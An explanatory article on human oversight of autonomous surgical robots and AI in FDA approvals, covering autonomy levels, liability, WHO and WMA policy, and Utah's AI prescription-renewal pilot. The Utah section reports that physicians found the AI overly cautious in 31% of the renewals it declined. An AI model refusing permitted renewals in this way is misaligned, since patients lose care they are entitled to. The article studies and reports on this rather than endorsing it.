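# Human approval of autonomous surgery and of AI-assisted drug approval decisions

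## What human approval means in an operating room and at a drug regulator

Before a machine operates on a patient or a new drug reaches the market, people have to give permission at several points. A regulator decides whether a company may sell the product, and a doctor and a patient decide whether to use it in a particular case. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in both kinds of decision. Some surgical robots plan a cut and carry it out, and staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises drugs and medical devices in the United States, have had a generative AI assistant called Elsa since June 2025. US federal agencies have been replacing the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) since an executive order of September 2026, so readers may see the new term on FDA pages. A notice about the change appears, for example, at the top of the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic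 Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), which announces a public workshop on 2 and 3 December.

In a knee replacement with the TSolution One, a robot from the US company Think Surgical, software plans the operation around the patient's anatomy. The surgeon checks the plan, changes it if necessary and approves it, and the robot then mills the bone by itself. Accepting the complete planned action before the robot starts is called plan approval. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes the surgeon's role during milling as watching the monitor and the cutting tool. If the cutter goes wrong, there may be very little time to stop it.

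An FDA official about to approve a new drug might have the reviewers' analyses of the clinical trials and a summary written by an AI assistant. The official has time to go back to the trial data or question the reviewers, and can wait a week before signing. But the decision will affect everyone who later takes the drug, whereas the surgeon's approval covered one knee. If the summary leaves out a sign of liver damage, the official can't discover the omission by reading the summary alone.

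### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual vocabulary for human control of AI comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) dates the guidelines to 8 April 2019 and describes the group as independent, although the European Commission set it up. The guidelines are not legally binding, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act later created a legal duty of human oversight.

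In the guidelines, *human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system. For a treatment, this requires a person to act or approve before each relevant decision of the system takes effect. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Human-in-command* means that a person decides whether, when and how to use the system, can overrule it, and is accountable for the result. After the guidelines, the expert group published an assessment list in July 2020. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the list equates in-the-loop with direct control and on-the-loop with supervisory control. In the list, human-in-command includes the freedom not to use the system in a particular situation.

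Chen's essay on healthcare AI, *Beyond "Human in the Loop"*, treats the three terms as separate functions at different points in a system's life, not as degrees of strictness with command at the top. An insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery shows why he is right. Nobody approves each change of dose, but a doctor prescribed the pump and can withdraw it, so a person is in command without being in the loop. Conversely, a radiologist may have to confirm every finding of a scan-reading program without having had any say in the hospital's decision to buy it.

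Who is in command is less clear. Chen places command with the organisation, because serious harm can come from a bad decision to deploy a system, such as using it on kinds of patients for whom nobody has validated it. The expert group's wording also covers the individual surgeon, because it refers to a "particular situation". Both readings apply in surgery, because the hospital chooses to own the robot and the surgeon chooses to use it on a given patient.

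In the knee operation, the surgeon is in the loop when approving the plan, on the loop while the robot mills, and in command throughout. Being on the loop is useful only if the surgeon can intervene in time. Agler (2026), writing as a deputy director of the FDA office for surgical devices, sets out risks of autonomy in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*. The first she lists is that the machine may execute an error before the user can interrupt or override it. She adds that people who interact less with a device may lose track of what it, or the patient, is doing.

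### Levels of surgical autonomy

Engineers and surgeons also grade robots by how autonomous they are. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that medical robots had no autonomy scale like the one for self-driving cars, and proposed six levels, from 0 to 5. Lee and colleagues adapted the scale to surgery and applied it to 49 FDA-cleared robots. Their scale has no official standing at the agency.

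Lee and colleagues sort robots by who or what performs four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the execution. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, trace these functions to an international technical report on medical electrical equipment. In the knee operation, they are working out possible cuts, choosing among them, milling the bone, and checking that the milling follows the plan.

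| Level | The surgeon's part | The robot's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Does everything | None | Surgery with hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Controls every movement continuously | Steadies, guides or limits those movements | The da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console |
| 2, task autonomy | Chooses the task and supplies the information for it | Carries out a preprogrammed action | The AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a treatment map |
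| 3, conditional autonomy | Selects or revises a plan and approves it | Proposes plans for this patient and carries out the approved one | The TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Approves the plan and supervises | Selects the best plan, carries it out, makes minor changes on the way and can finish without help | None among the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed |
| 5, full autonomy | May supervise, but need not approve | Plans, decides and operates | None among the robots that Lee and colleagues reviewed |

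Most of the 49 robots were at level 1. Yang and colleagues describe the move from level 1 to level 2 as a change from continuous to discrete control. In their suturing example, the surgeon indicates where a running stitch should go, then monitors the robot as it sews. They compare a level 4 robot to a surgical resident who performs the operation under a senior surgeon's supervision.

Experts disagree about which level each machine belongs at. Yang and colleagues put a robot that only follows the surgeon's hands at level 0. Lee and colleagues put it at level 1 and keep level 0 for operations without a robot. Experts disagree more about bone milling. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate it at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. For the same reason, they give level 4 to laser eye surgery, in which the laser runs a programmed sequence.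 It would probably be level 2 under Lee and colleagues' definitions, because the surgeon sets the parameters. Those definitions are more useful for questions about approval because they depend on who chose the plan, while Gumbs and colleagues' ratings depend mostly on what did the cutting.

The FDA's terms fit the scale awkwardly. The agency uses the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" and explains in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and professionals, that such a device is not really a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control. That description fits the da Vinci well but poorly fits a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

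A higher level of autonomy does not mean a more dangerous operation. One of the level 3 robots in Lee and colleagues' review harvests hair follicles for transplants, while surgeons use level 1 devices in heart surgery. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA outlined a possible scheme that considers both autonomy and risk. Lenz (2026) describes its two axes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One runs from functions that do not direct any action, through those that direct one and those that take one under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous functions. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The law firm Covington & Burling notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the scheme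 resembles the risk matrix in the FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug decisions. The two fields therefore share a rough way of thinking about risk, although nobody grades drug reviewers' software from 0 to 5.

### Four permissions

When the FDA grants marketing authorisation for a surgical robot, it permits the manufacturer to sell the device for a stated use. The device's indications for use specify what it is for, on whom it may be used and by whom. The FDA regulates the device but generally not the practice of medicine, so its approval does not settle who may operate on whom. It makes sure that manufacturers of surgical robots set up training programmes, but it does not supervise or accredit the training of surgeons.

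A licensing board, not the FDA, allows a doctor to practise. A specialty board may also certify the doctor in a field such as orthopaedics, and the hospital checks that the surgeon has the credentials for the procedure. The FDA advises hospitals and surgeons to make sure surgeons are trained on each robot model, because robots that look alike may work differently.

The patient then has to consent. This consent covers only that patient and that operation, and it depends on what the surgeon can explain. *The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, a discussion at the Hamlyn Symposium, a surgical robotics meeting, raised the worry that consent becomes a formality if the surgeon cannot say what the system is doing, how uncertain it is and how it might fail. The worry is reasonable, though patients have long consented to treatments that their doctors only partly understood. Patients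 probably most need to know who will make decisions during the operation, and a surgeon can explain that without understanding the software.

The last of the four approvals is the surgeon's approval of a specific act at the time it is carried out. Only here can the surgeon take account of what they see once the operation has begun. This approval may cover a single movement, as with the da Vinci, or a whole plan, as with the TSolution One.

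Cancer surgery shows how much these permissions can differ. The FDA relied on 30 days of patient follow-up to clear robots for operations such as hysterectomy and prostatectomy, which surgeons often perform on people with cancer. It warns that these clearances did not establish longer-term results such as survival. The surgeon and the patient therefore still have to decide whether a robot is the right choice for a particular tumour.

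Like the official who clears a robot, the FDA official in the second scene lets a company sell a product. The approval most like the surgeon's comes later, when a doctor prescribes the drug to a patient. If the official has made a mistake, that doctor may still notice that the drug does not suit the patient, but no one makes a similar check after a surgeon approves a cut.

Greater autonomy would blur the line between approving a product and licensing a practitioner. Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be practising medicine, which the FDA does not regulate. They suggest that the FDA certify the safety of the robot's design and the medical profession license the "robotic surgeon", as it licenses human ones. The FDA has since begun to borrow from the licensing idea. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the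 agency was considering a "competency-based approach" for generative AI devices. Lenz describes the approach as modelled on medical training, with its licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. Devices would undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety, followed by checks on real or realistic cases. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says the paper is for discussion only and leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

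### How a device or a drug gets permission in the United States

The FDA classifies devices as Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk), and the class largely determines a device's route to market.

In the *510(k)* route, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the "predicate". If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. The *De Novo* route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The agency classifies the new device by its risk and sets controls for it, and later devices can use it as a predicate. *Premarket approval* (PMA), the most demanding route, applies to class III devices. The company must show that the device itself is safe and effective, not just similar to an older one. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* also lists several less common routes, including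 a humanitarian exemption, which Agler says is open to devices for fewer than 8,000 patients a year in the United States.

An industry survey cited by Yang and colleagues put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through premarket approval. The survey also reported times of 10 months for 510(k) and 54 months for premarket approval, but these are harder to compare because one was measured from filing and the other from first contact with the agency. Agler warned developers that adding autonomy to a class II device may mean it needs premarket approval.

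An *investigational device exemption* (IDE) allows a device to be studied in people but gives no right to market it. If the device poses a significant risk, as an implant or a surgical robot might, the FDA must approve the exemption before the study can enrol anyone. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Investigational Device Exemption Applications and Pre Submissions* (2023), researchers consult the FDA, apply, receive a response within 30 days, complete the approval process with their ethics board and only then begin. For studies without significant risk, the ethics board's agreement is enough, according to the FDA's *IDE Approval Process*. Investigators must still obtain and document informed consent, and the device must carry a label that limits it to research.

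When the FDA approves a drug, it allows a company to sell the drug for a stated use, with a label whose wording the agency also approves. The agency must first find that the evidence shows the drug works for that use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

### What "AI-authorised" would mean

An act is AI-authorised when the system itself decides that the act should happen. This excludes a cut that the TSolution One executes on a surgeon's authority, and a decision that an official makes with the help of an AI summary.

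On Lee and colleagues' scale, a level 4 robot selects the plan but waits for the surgeon's approval, while a level 5 robot does not wait. Yang and colleagues' earlier scale is less clear about approval. Its level 4 robot "can make medical decisions" under a doctor's supervision, but they don't specify whether the doctor must agree before the robot acts or may simply watch and object.

Even under the sharper definition, a level 4 robot makes minor changes to the plan during the operation that nobody approves individually. It may also prompt the surgeon to step in when its uncertainty exceeds the limits for guaranteed safety, but the robot itself estimates that uncertainty. A surgeon who approves such a plan therefore also accepts the robot's assessment of when to prompt them. Each manufacturer and regulator would have to decide, for each procedure, how much the robot may change before it needs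 new approval.

An implanted defibrillator comes close to AI-authorised treatment outside the operating room. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm, determines that a shock is needed and delivers it, with no clinician involved at that moment. Gumbs and colleagues call such devices level 5 "in all but name" and conclude that medicine has already accepted autonomy. Their conclusion holds for the shock, which is a narrow, programmed response to an emergency in a patient who agreed to the implant beforehand. Acceptance of these shocks is weak evidence that doctors or patients would let a machine decide that somebody needs an operation.

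At the FDA, an approval would be AI-authorised if the software's assessment put the drug on the market without an official's decision. A harder case is one where an official formally authorises the drug but only signs what the summary recommends. In Chen's view, the official protects patients only if they have the competence, authority, context and time to judge independently. An official who sees only the summary lacks the context, even if they are senior and have plenty of time.

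## Why medicine is held to human command, and where it is not

An official who signs whatever an AI summary recommends still satisfies a rule that a human must decide. Whether that is good enough depends on what the rule is for. Doctors, lawyers and regulators give several reasons for requiring a human decision, and the reasons don't all support the same rule.

### The reasons for a human decision

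A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct can sometimes repair it but can't undo the cut, so checking is most useful before the act. A human needs to do the checking only if a person would catch errors that a machine would miss. Waiting for approval can also do harm. If an implanted defibrillator needed a cardiologist's approval before each shock, the patient could die during the call. The risk of irreversible harm therefore justifies human approval when waiting does little harm and the person can spot the error in time to prevent it. A surgeon who reviews the plan for a knee replacement meets both conditions, but one who watches the cutter at work may not.

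Patients usually consent to an operation by a particular surgeon, whom they can question. *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a 2025 paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), sets out what surgeons should tell patients when AI is involved. They should explain whether the system is a diagnostic aid, a guide or an active participant in the operation, how the surgeon can override it, what could go wrong with it and what care would be like without it. They should also disclose their own experience with the system.

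None of this requires the surgeon to approve each cut. A patient who understands that a robot will mill the bone can agree to that. Consent becomes a stronger reason for human command once the patient is under anaesthetic. Someone wearing an insulin pump can switch it off, but an anaesthetised patient can't withdraw consent or answer a question. If something unexpected happens, somebody has to judge what the patient would have wanted, and the surgeon who talked to the patient beforehand is well placed to do that.

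The third reason is that a patient can sue a surgeon and a licensing board can stop the surgeon from practising, while nobody can do either to software. But patients can also sue companies and hospitals, so the law could hold someone responsible for an autonomous robot's actions without requiring a surgeon to approve them. If a surgeon is blamed for harm they had no real power to prevent, the manufacturer has less reason to fix the product.

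Patients also can't check the work themselves. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, give this as a reason for physicians to oversee AI that diagnoses or treats autonomously. A physician may notice that a product is performing badly, but a patient using it alone probably won't. Reports to the regulator are a poor substitute because they come after the harm, and the paper cites an FDA estimate that people report only 0.5% of incidents with medical devices.

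This is probably the best of the general reasons, but it calls for an expert check at some point, not necessarily in every case. Experts can test a program on thousands of retinal photographs before anyone relies on it. Checking each case helps most when cases differ in ways the tests did not cover, as they do in abdominal surgery.

An official at a drug regulator who misreads a trial may expose millions of people to a harmful drug, and years may pass before anyone notices. Approval decisions therefore call for great care, though wrongly refusing a good drug can harm just as many people. Surgical robots could also cause harm on a large scale, because a software fault could recur in every hospital that had installed that version, whereas one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients.

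A public authority also has to give reasons for its decisions. A company whose drug the FDA refuses can ask why and go to court, and US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. An AI system can write a fluent justification, but the text may not describe how the system reached its output. An official who adopts the justification has to be able to defend it under questioning, so signing an unread file doesn't fulfil the duty to give reasons. This duty supports requiring a person more clearly than the other arguments do.

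### What the World Health Organization and the World Medical Association ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on AI for health in 2021, and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2022), reissued it. Under the guidance, humans "should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The same passage allows the amount of oversight to vary with the risk, as long as it is meaningful. Clinicians should be able to override the system, and people may choose how much discretion to leave it. "Full control" is therefore closer to human-in-command than to a person approving every act.

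WHO worries that when many parties share responsibility, none of them takes it. It suggests a no-fault model in which everyone who developed or deployed the technology is responsible for harm, regardless of their intent or how much control they had. It also acknowledges that most countries have not settled in law how to divide responsibility between manufacturers and clinicians.

WHO's later guidance covers large multimodal models, a kind of generative AI that can take in several types of data, such as text and images. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) dates this guidance to 18 January 2024. WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards. It recommends, among other things, that they offer developers public computing power and data on condition that the developers follow ethical principles.

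The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, has a stricter written policy. In October 2025 it replaced its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019) with the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). The new statement calls for a "physician-in-the-loop": a licensed physician must review all AI outputs and have the final say on them before they affect care. Read literally, this would forbid a screening program that sends patients to a specialist without a doctor's review. Yet the preamble accepts that AI may work independently in "specific, well-defined tasks" if humans remain accountable. The WMA doesn't list these tasks, so a manufacturer and a medical association could cite the statement for opposite conclusions.

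The World Medical Association wants patients to be able to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible. If the technology is too hard to explain fully, it would accept "consent for governance", in which patients trust physicians, hospitals and regulators. Most people already consent to anaesthesia in roughly this way, but such consent is only as good as the oversight behind it.

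WHO's guidance and the WMA's statements do not bind hospitals, manufacturers or courts, though a national association may adopt a WMA statement in its own code of ethics. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reported the American Medical Association's latest policies in June, and those are not binding either. Doctors and hospitals do have to obey the law: the statutes that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, the rules on devices, the law of negligence and, in Europe, the AI Act. Legislatures can change or suspend these laws.

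### Who is liable when a surgeon follows or overrides an AI

Under US malpractice law, surgeons are negligent if their care falls below what a reasonably competent surgeon in the same specialty would have provided in similar circumstances. Suppose a program labels the anatomy on the video screen during a gallbladder operation. It marks the common bile duct, which must stay intact, as the duct to cut, and the surgeon cuts it. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the surgeon is negligent if a prudent colleague would have recognised the error. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or faulty diagnostic software, because a doctor must verify critical information independently.

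Suppose instead that the program is right and the surgeon, sure of their own first impression, ignores it and cuts the common bile duct. The same standard applies, so the surgeon is judged on whether it was reasonable to ignore the program. Overriding an AI gives no automatic protection. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public, judging hypothetical cases of harm to a patient, did not blame clinicians any less for having rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care. Jurors may think the same way, but the survey is not a legal precedent, and there are few precedents on surgical AI. If surgeons come to use such programs routinely, ignoring one will probably become harder to defend.

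The manufacturer may be liable for a defective design, for poor testing or for failing to warn users that nobody has validated the system on certain patients. A hospital may be liable if it did not vet the system, skipped updates or kept using it after its performance declined. All three parties can contribute to one injury. A manufacturer may also use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to pass the cost to the hospital, so the party that pays may not be the one that made the mistake.

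In interview studies, surgeons have generally accepted final responsibility as "captain of the ship". The WMA agrees that final responsibility must always lie with the physician, but it also wants liability to reflect each party's role. These positions are compatible if responsibility means a professional duty to the patient and liability means who pays damages. They are harder to reconcile when a robot departs from an approved plan faster than anyone could stop it. The surgeon can then be held responsible for choosing the robot and approving the plan, but can hardly be held responsible for the cut itself.

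Hashimoto and colleagues propose that surgeons obtain certification for each AI tool they use. A surgeon who lacked this certification and did not tell the patient could then be in breach of informed consent, even if they had operated competently. This would give courts a simple fact to check, but it would not help them decide who caused an injury.

### Devices that act without case-by-case approval

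Implanted defibrillators and self-adjusting insulin pumps don't fit the model of human control implied by the WMA's definition, which might seem the strictest of any field. Neither does IDx-DR, a program that the FDA authorised in 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its output indicates whether staff in an ordinary doctor's office should refer the patient to an eye specialist, and no doctor has to read the photograph first.

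| System | Choices open to it | What an error can cause | Time for a person to decide | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Treat a dangerous heart rhythm or hold back | A painful, needless shock, or death if it fails to act | Almost none | Clinical trials |
| Automated insulin delivery | Raise, lower or stop the insulin | Dangerously low or high blood sugar | Minutes, day and night | Clinical trials |
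| Autonomous retinal screening | Refer the patient or advise another test later | Missed disease or a needless referral | Days | A clinical trial |
| Utah's AI prescription renewal | Renew an existing prescription or pass the case to a doctor | Side effects or a harmful interaction between drugs | Hours or days | The pilot itself |
| Autonomous gallbladder removal | Many possible cuts and clips, depending on the anatomy | Bleeding or a severed bile duct | Seconds or minutes | Experiments on pig organs |

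Lack of time explains why nobody approves each shock or change of insulin, but it doesn't explain retinal screening, because a specialist could look at the photograph the next day. Low risk doesn't explain all three either, since too much insulin can kill. The three established devices all have a narrow range of actions, and trials tested those actions. When a device has only a few options, a trial can cover most of what it will do. This is much harder for an operation on soft tissue, because the tissue moves and varies between patients, and an early mistake changes every later step.

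The dividing line therefore falls between different surgical tasks. Milling bone to an approved plan, unlike removing a gallbladder, is a narrow task that researchers can test thoroughly. A doctor or clinic also remains in command of all three established devices.

Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA set the level of oversight for each AI product. Their model is the rules for nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe. In Massachusetts they may practise independently, in Arkansas they need a collaborative agreement with a physician, and in Florida they work under a physician's supervision. AI products would likewise work independently, under a collaborative protocol or under a supervisory one. Each protocol would specify how trained physicians oversee the product and which functions are switched on.

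Only the lowest-risk products would work independently. That is sensible for software that gives advice but awkward for defibrillators, which are high-risk and can't wait for permission. A physician could oversee one only by setting it up and later reviewing what it did.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

The hardest of these cases to classify is in Utah. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company while Doctronic follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. The contract, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), runs for 12 months. The office gets its authority from a 2024 law that lets the state temporarily waive rules to test AI.

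A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The system looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The pilot began with 192 drugs, and the state has since removed one.

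In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts of phase two differ. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says a clinician would review prescriptions soon after the system issued them. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases. A review of every renewal could catch a bad one before the patient had taken much of the drug, while a 10% sample would miss most bad renewals. In phase three, clinicians would check only a random sample.

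The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. That figure makes the system look better than it is, because physicians sought a second opinion only after a disagreement, when it could only raise the figure. Among the cases the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was overly cautious in 31%. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, which would presumably also let through more that a doctor would have stopped.

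The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, restates the results as physicians agreeing with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for routine renewals, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and people who check a machine's work tend to accept it. The state has started an independent evaluation.

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely.

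The dispute in Utah has been mostly about command. In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. That answer was fair for phase one, but the board was also objecting to the later phases, when no physician would approve a renewal in advance. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

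Federal law is a separate problem, because a state can waive only its own rules. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic regards its system as part of medical practice, which states regulate, while some experts think it is a device that the FDA should oversee. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

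By October, Utah had pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state has also asked its medical board to consider long-term rules. One option is to license AI like a physician, after training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

### The case against requiring a human

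Human control also harms some patients. Hashimoto and colleagues point to a 2003 study that traced bile duct injuries in keyhole gallbladder surgery to surgeons misperceiving what they saw. Doctors are scarce, and Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. If a specialist must operate, a stroke patient who lives too far from one to be treated in time may get no operation.

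A 2026 commentary in the journal *JAMA Surgery* took the need for human oversight for granted and argued that surgeons should lead in defining it. It said that US and European rules don't explain what oversight means in an operating room, where people have seconds to decide. It warned that engineers, administrators and regulators, working without surgeons, would write rules that misplaced liability and eroded surgical skill.

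*Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026) is a reply written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Singer agrees that the rules are vague and liability is unclear, but opposes giving central control to either regulators or surgeons. He argues that professional bodies also protect their members, for example by using licensing rules to keep out nurse practitioners. He would let patients choose whether to accept AI-assisted surgery, require companies to disclose what their systems can and can't do, and let independent bodies certify systems but not forbid them. He would assign liability by control rather than tradition, so manufacturers would be liable for defects and clinicians for the decisions they actually control.

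Some evidence supports his suspicion of professional gatekeeping. Morrell and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that letting nurse practitioners work independently improved access to care, especially in rural areas, without lowering its quality. They predict similar benefits from independent AI, but the review covered trained, licensed people and did not test software.

Singer is right about liability. It makes little sense to hold a surgeon responsible for a movement they could neither foresee nor stop, and his rule would give manufacturers a strong reason to make safe robots. But his rule is less convincing as a replacement for prior approval. A lawsuit comes after the injury, may take years, and requires the patient to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't examine. A small company may not be able to pay. Patient choice is also a weak replacement. Unconscious patients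 can't choose, and other patients need reliable evidence, which companies often produce because regulators won't let them sell the product otherwise.

The evidence that autonomy would save lives is also thin. Singer mentions a robot that joined pieces of intestine more consistently than expert surgeons, but success at one task doesn't show that a robot can manage a whole operation and its complications. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. He counted the drug's cost among those difficulties, and faster renewals won't lower it.

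If a patient has access to a good surgeon, an autonomous robot would have to do better than that surgeon, or than the surgeon and robot together, but if the patient would otherwise go untreated, it would only have to do better than no operation. The case for dropping the human requirement is therefore strongest where no surgeon is available, and trials could begin there. Utah's phases are a sensible way to gather evidence on renewals, since a doctor who reviews a bad renewal the next day can still cancel it. Surgery has no equivalent of phase two because later review can't undo a robot's cut.

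## Cleared robots that cut, drill or harvest on their own

Surgical robots that already cut on their own rely on a person approving the plan beforehand rather than on later review. How well this protects the patient depends largely on whether the plan still matches the body once cutting starts.

### How many robots act by themselves

Lee and colleagues found the robots for their review by downloading the FDA's 510(k) and De Novo records from January 2015 onwards and searching its register of device identifiers, most recently in December 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records and traced the relevant ones to 49 distinct robots, counting older and newer versions of a machine as one. The team graded each robot by its most autonomous function, putting 42 (86%) at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

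| Robot and maker | Level | Used for | What it does by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSolution One, Think Surgical | 3 | Hip and knee replacement | Mills bone to a plan |
| ARTAS iX, Venus Concept | 3 | Hair transplants | Tracks and harvests hair follicles |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, Biobot | 3 | Prostate biopsy | Proposes where to take samples and positions the needle guide |
| AquaBeam, Procept BioRobotics | 2 | Enlarged prostate | Removes tissue with a waterjet |
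| TMINI, Think Surgical | 2 | Knee replacement | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements in a handheld tool |
| CorPath GRX, Corindus | 2 | Procedures inside blood vessels | Makes preset movements that help to steer instruments |
| Senhance, Asensus Surgical | 2 | Keyhole surgery | Moves the camera |

Machines other than these seven also act on tissue under a plan. Lee and colleagues left out robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound because those need no incision. But Gumbs and colleagues include radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while a clinician supervises.

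Few of the 49 robots used AI that learns from data. Most of the automation consisted of control loops, in which a machine measures its own position and corrects it. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two robots and advertised it on their websites for three more, including the ARTAS iX. The more autonomous robots were more likely to have clinical data in their FDA files. All three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2 had it, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1.

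The stakes vary even within level 3. If the ARTAS iX damages a hair follicle, the patient loses little. If a biopsy target is badly chosen, the biopsy could miss a cancer even if it causes no injury. A doctor who approves or changes the Mona Lisa's proposed targets therefore has to consider what those targets leave out.

Autonomy has not risen steadily since the review. In August 2024 the FDA cleared the Hydros, a successor to the AquaBeam, with AI that drafts part of the surgeon's plan. In March 2025 it cleared an AI function that moves the camera on Moon Surgical's Maestro. Think Surgical's newer robot, the TMINI, is a tool that the surgeon holds. Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application* (2020), an entry in an online collection of FDA device files, lists a TMINI clearance from March 2026. *A novel handheld wireless robot for total knee arthroplasty* (Sah, Womack and colleagues,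 2025), the first clinical series, compared one surgeon's first 25 TMINI operations with 25 manual ones. One of its authors works for Think Surgical.

### Milling a knee

The TSolution One descends from Robodoc, a robot that surgeons first used on patients in 1992. According to *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*, the FDA had authorised Robodoc for hip replacements by 2008. The agency cleared the TSolution One for knees in October 2019.

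*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the operation as its authors performed it in Singapore. The patient first has a CT scan, which planning software uses to build a three-dimensional model of the leg bones. The surgeon picks an implant from a digital library and positions it on the model so that the hip, knee and ankle will line up. This "virtual surgery" takes 15 to 20 minutes. The software then turns the plan into a fixed file of instructions for the robot's arm.

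The surgeon thus writes much of the plan and also approves it. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a level 3 robot also updates the plan during surgery. The machine in Singapore could not do this, so level 2 arguably describes it better.

In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee and fixes the thigh bone and shin bone rigidly to the robot with pins and a frame. The surgeon then touches a series of points on the bones with a probe, and the software uses them to match the real bones to the model. If this step, called registration, goes wrong, the robot will carry out a good plan in the wrong place, so the surgeon needs to approve both the plan and the match. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* describes operations with a newer robot of the same kind, in which the surgeon checks that the patient's knee agrees with the virtual one before clamping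 it to the machine.

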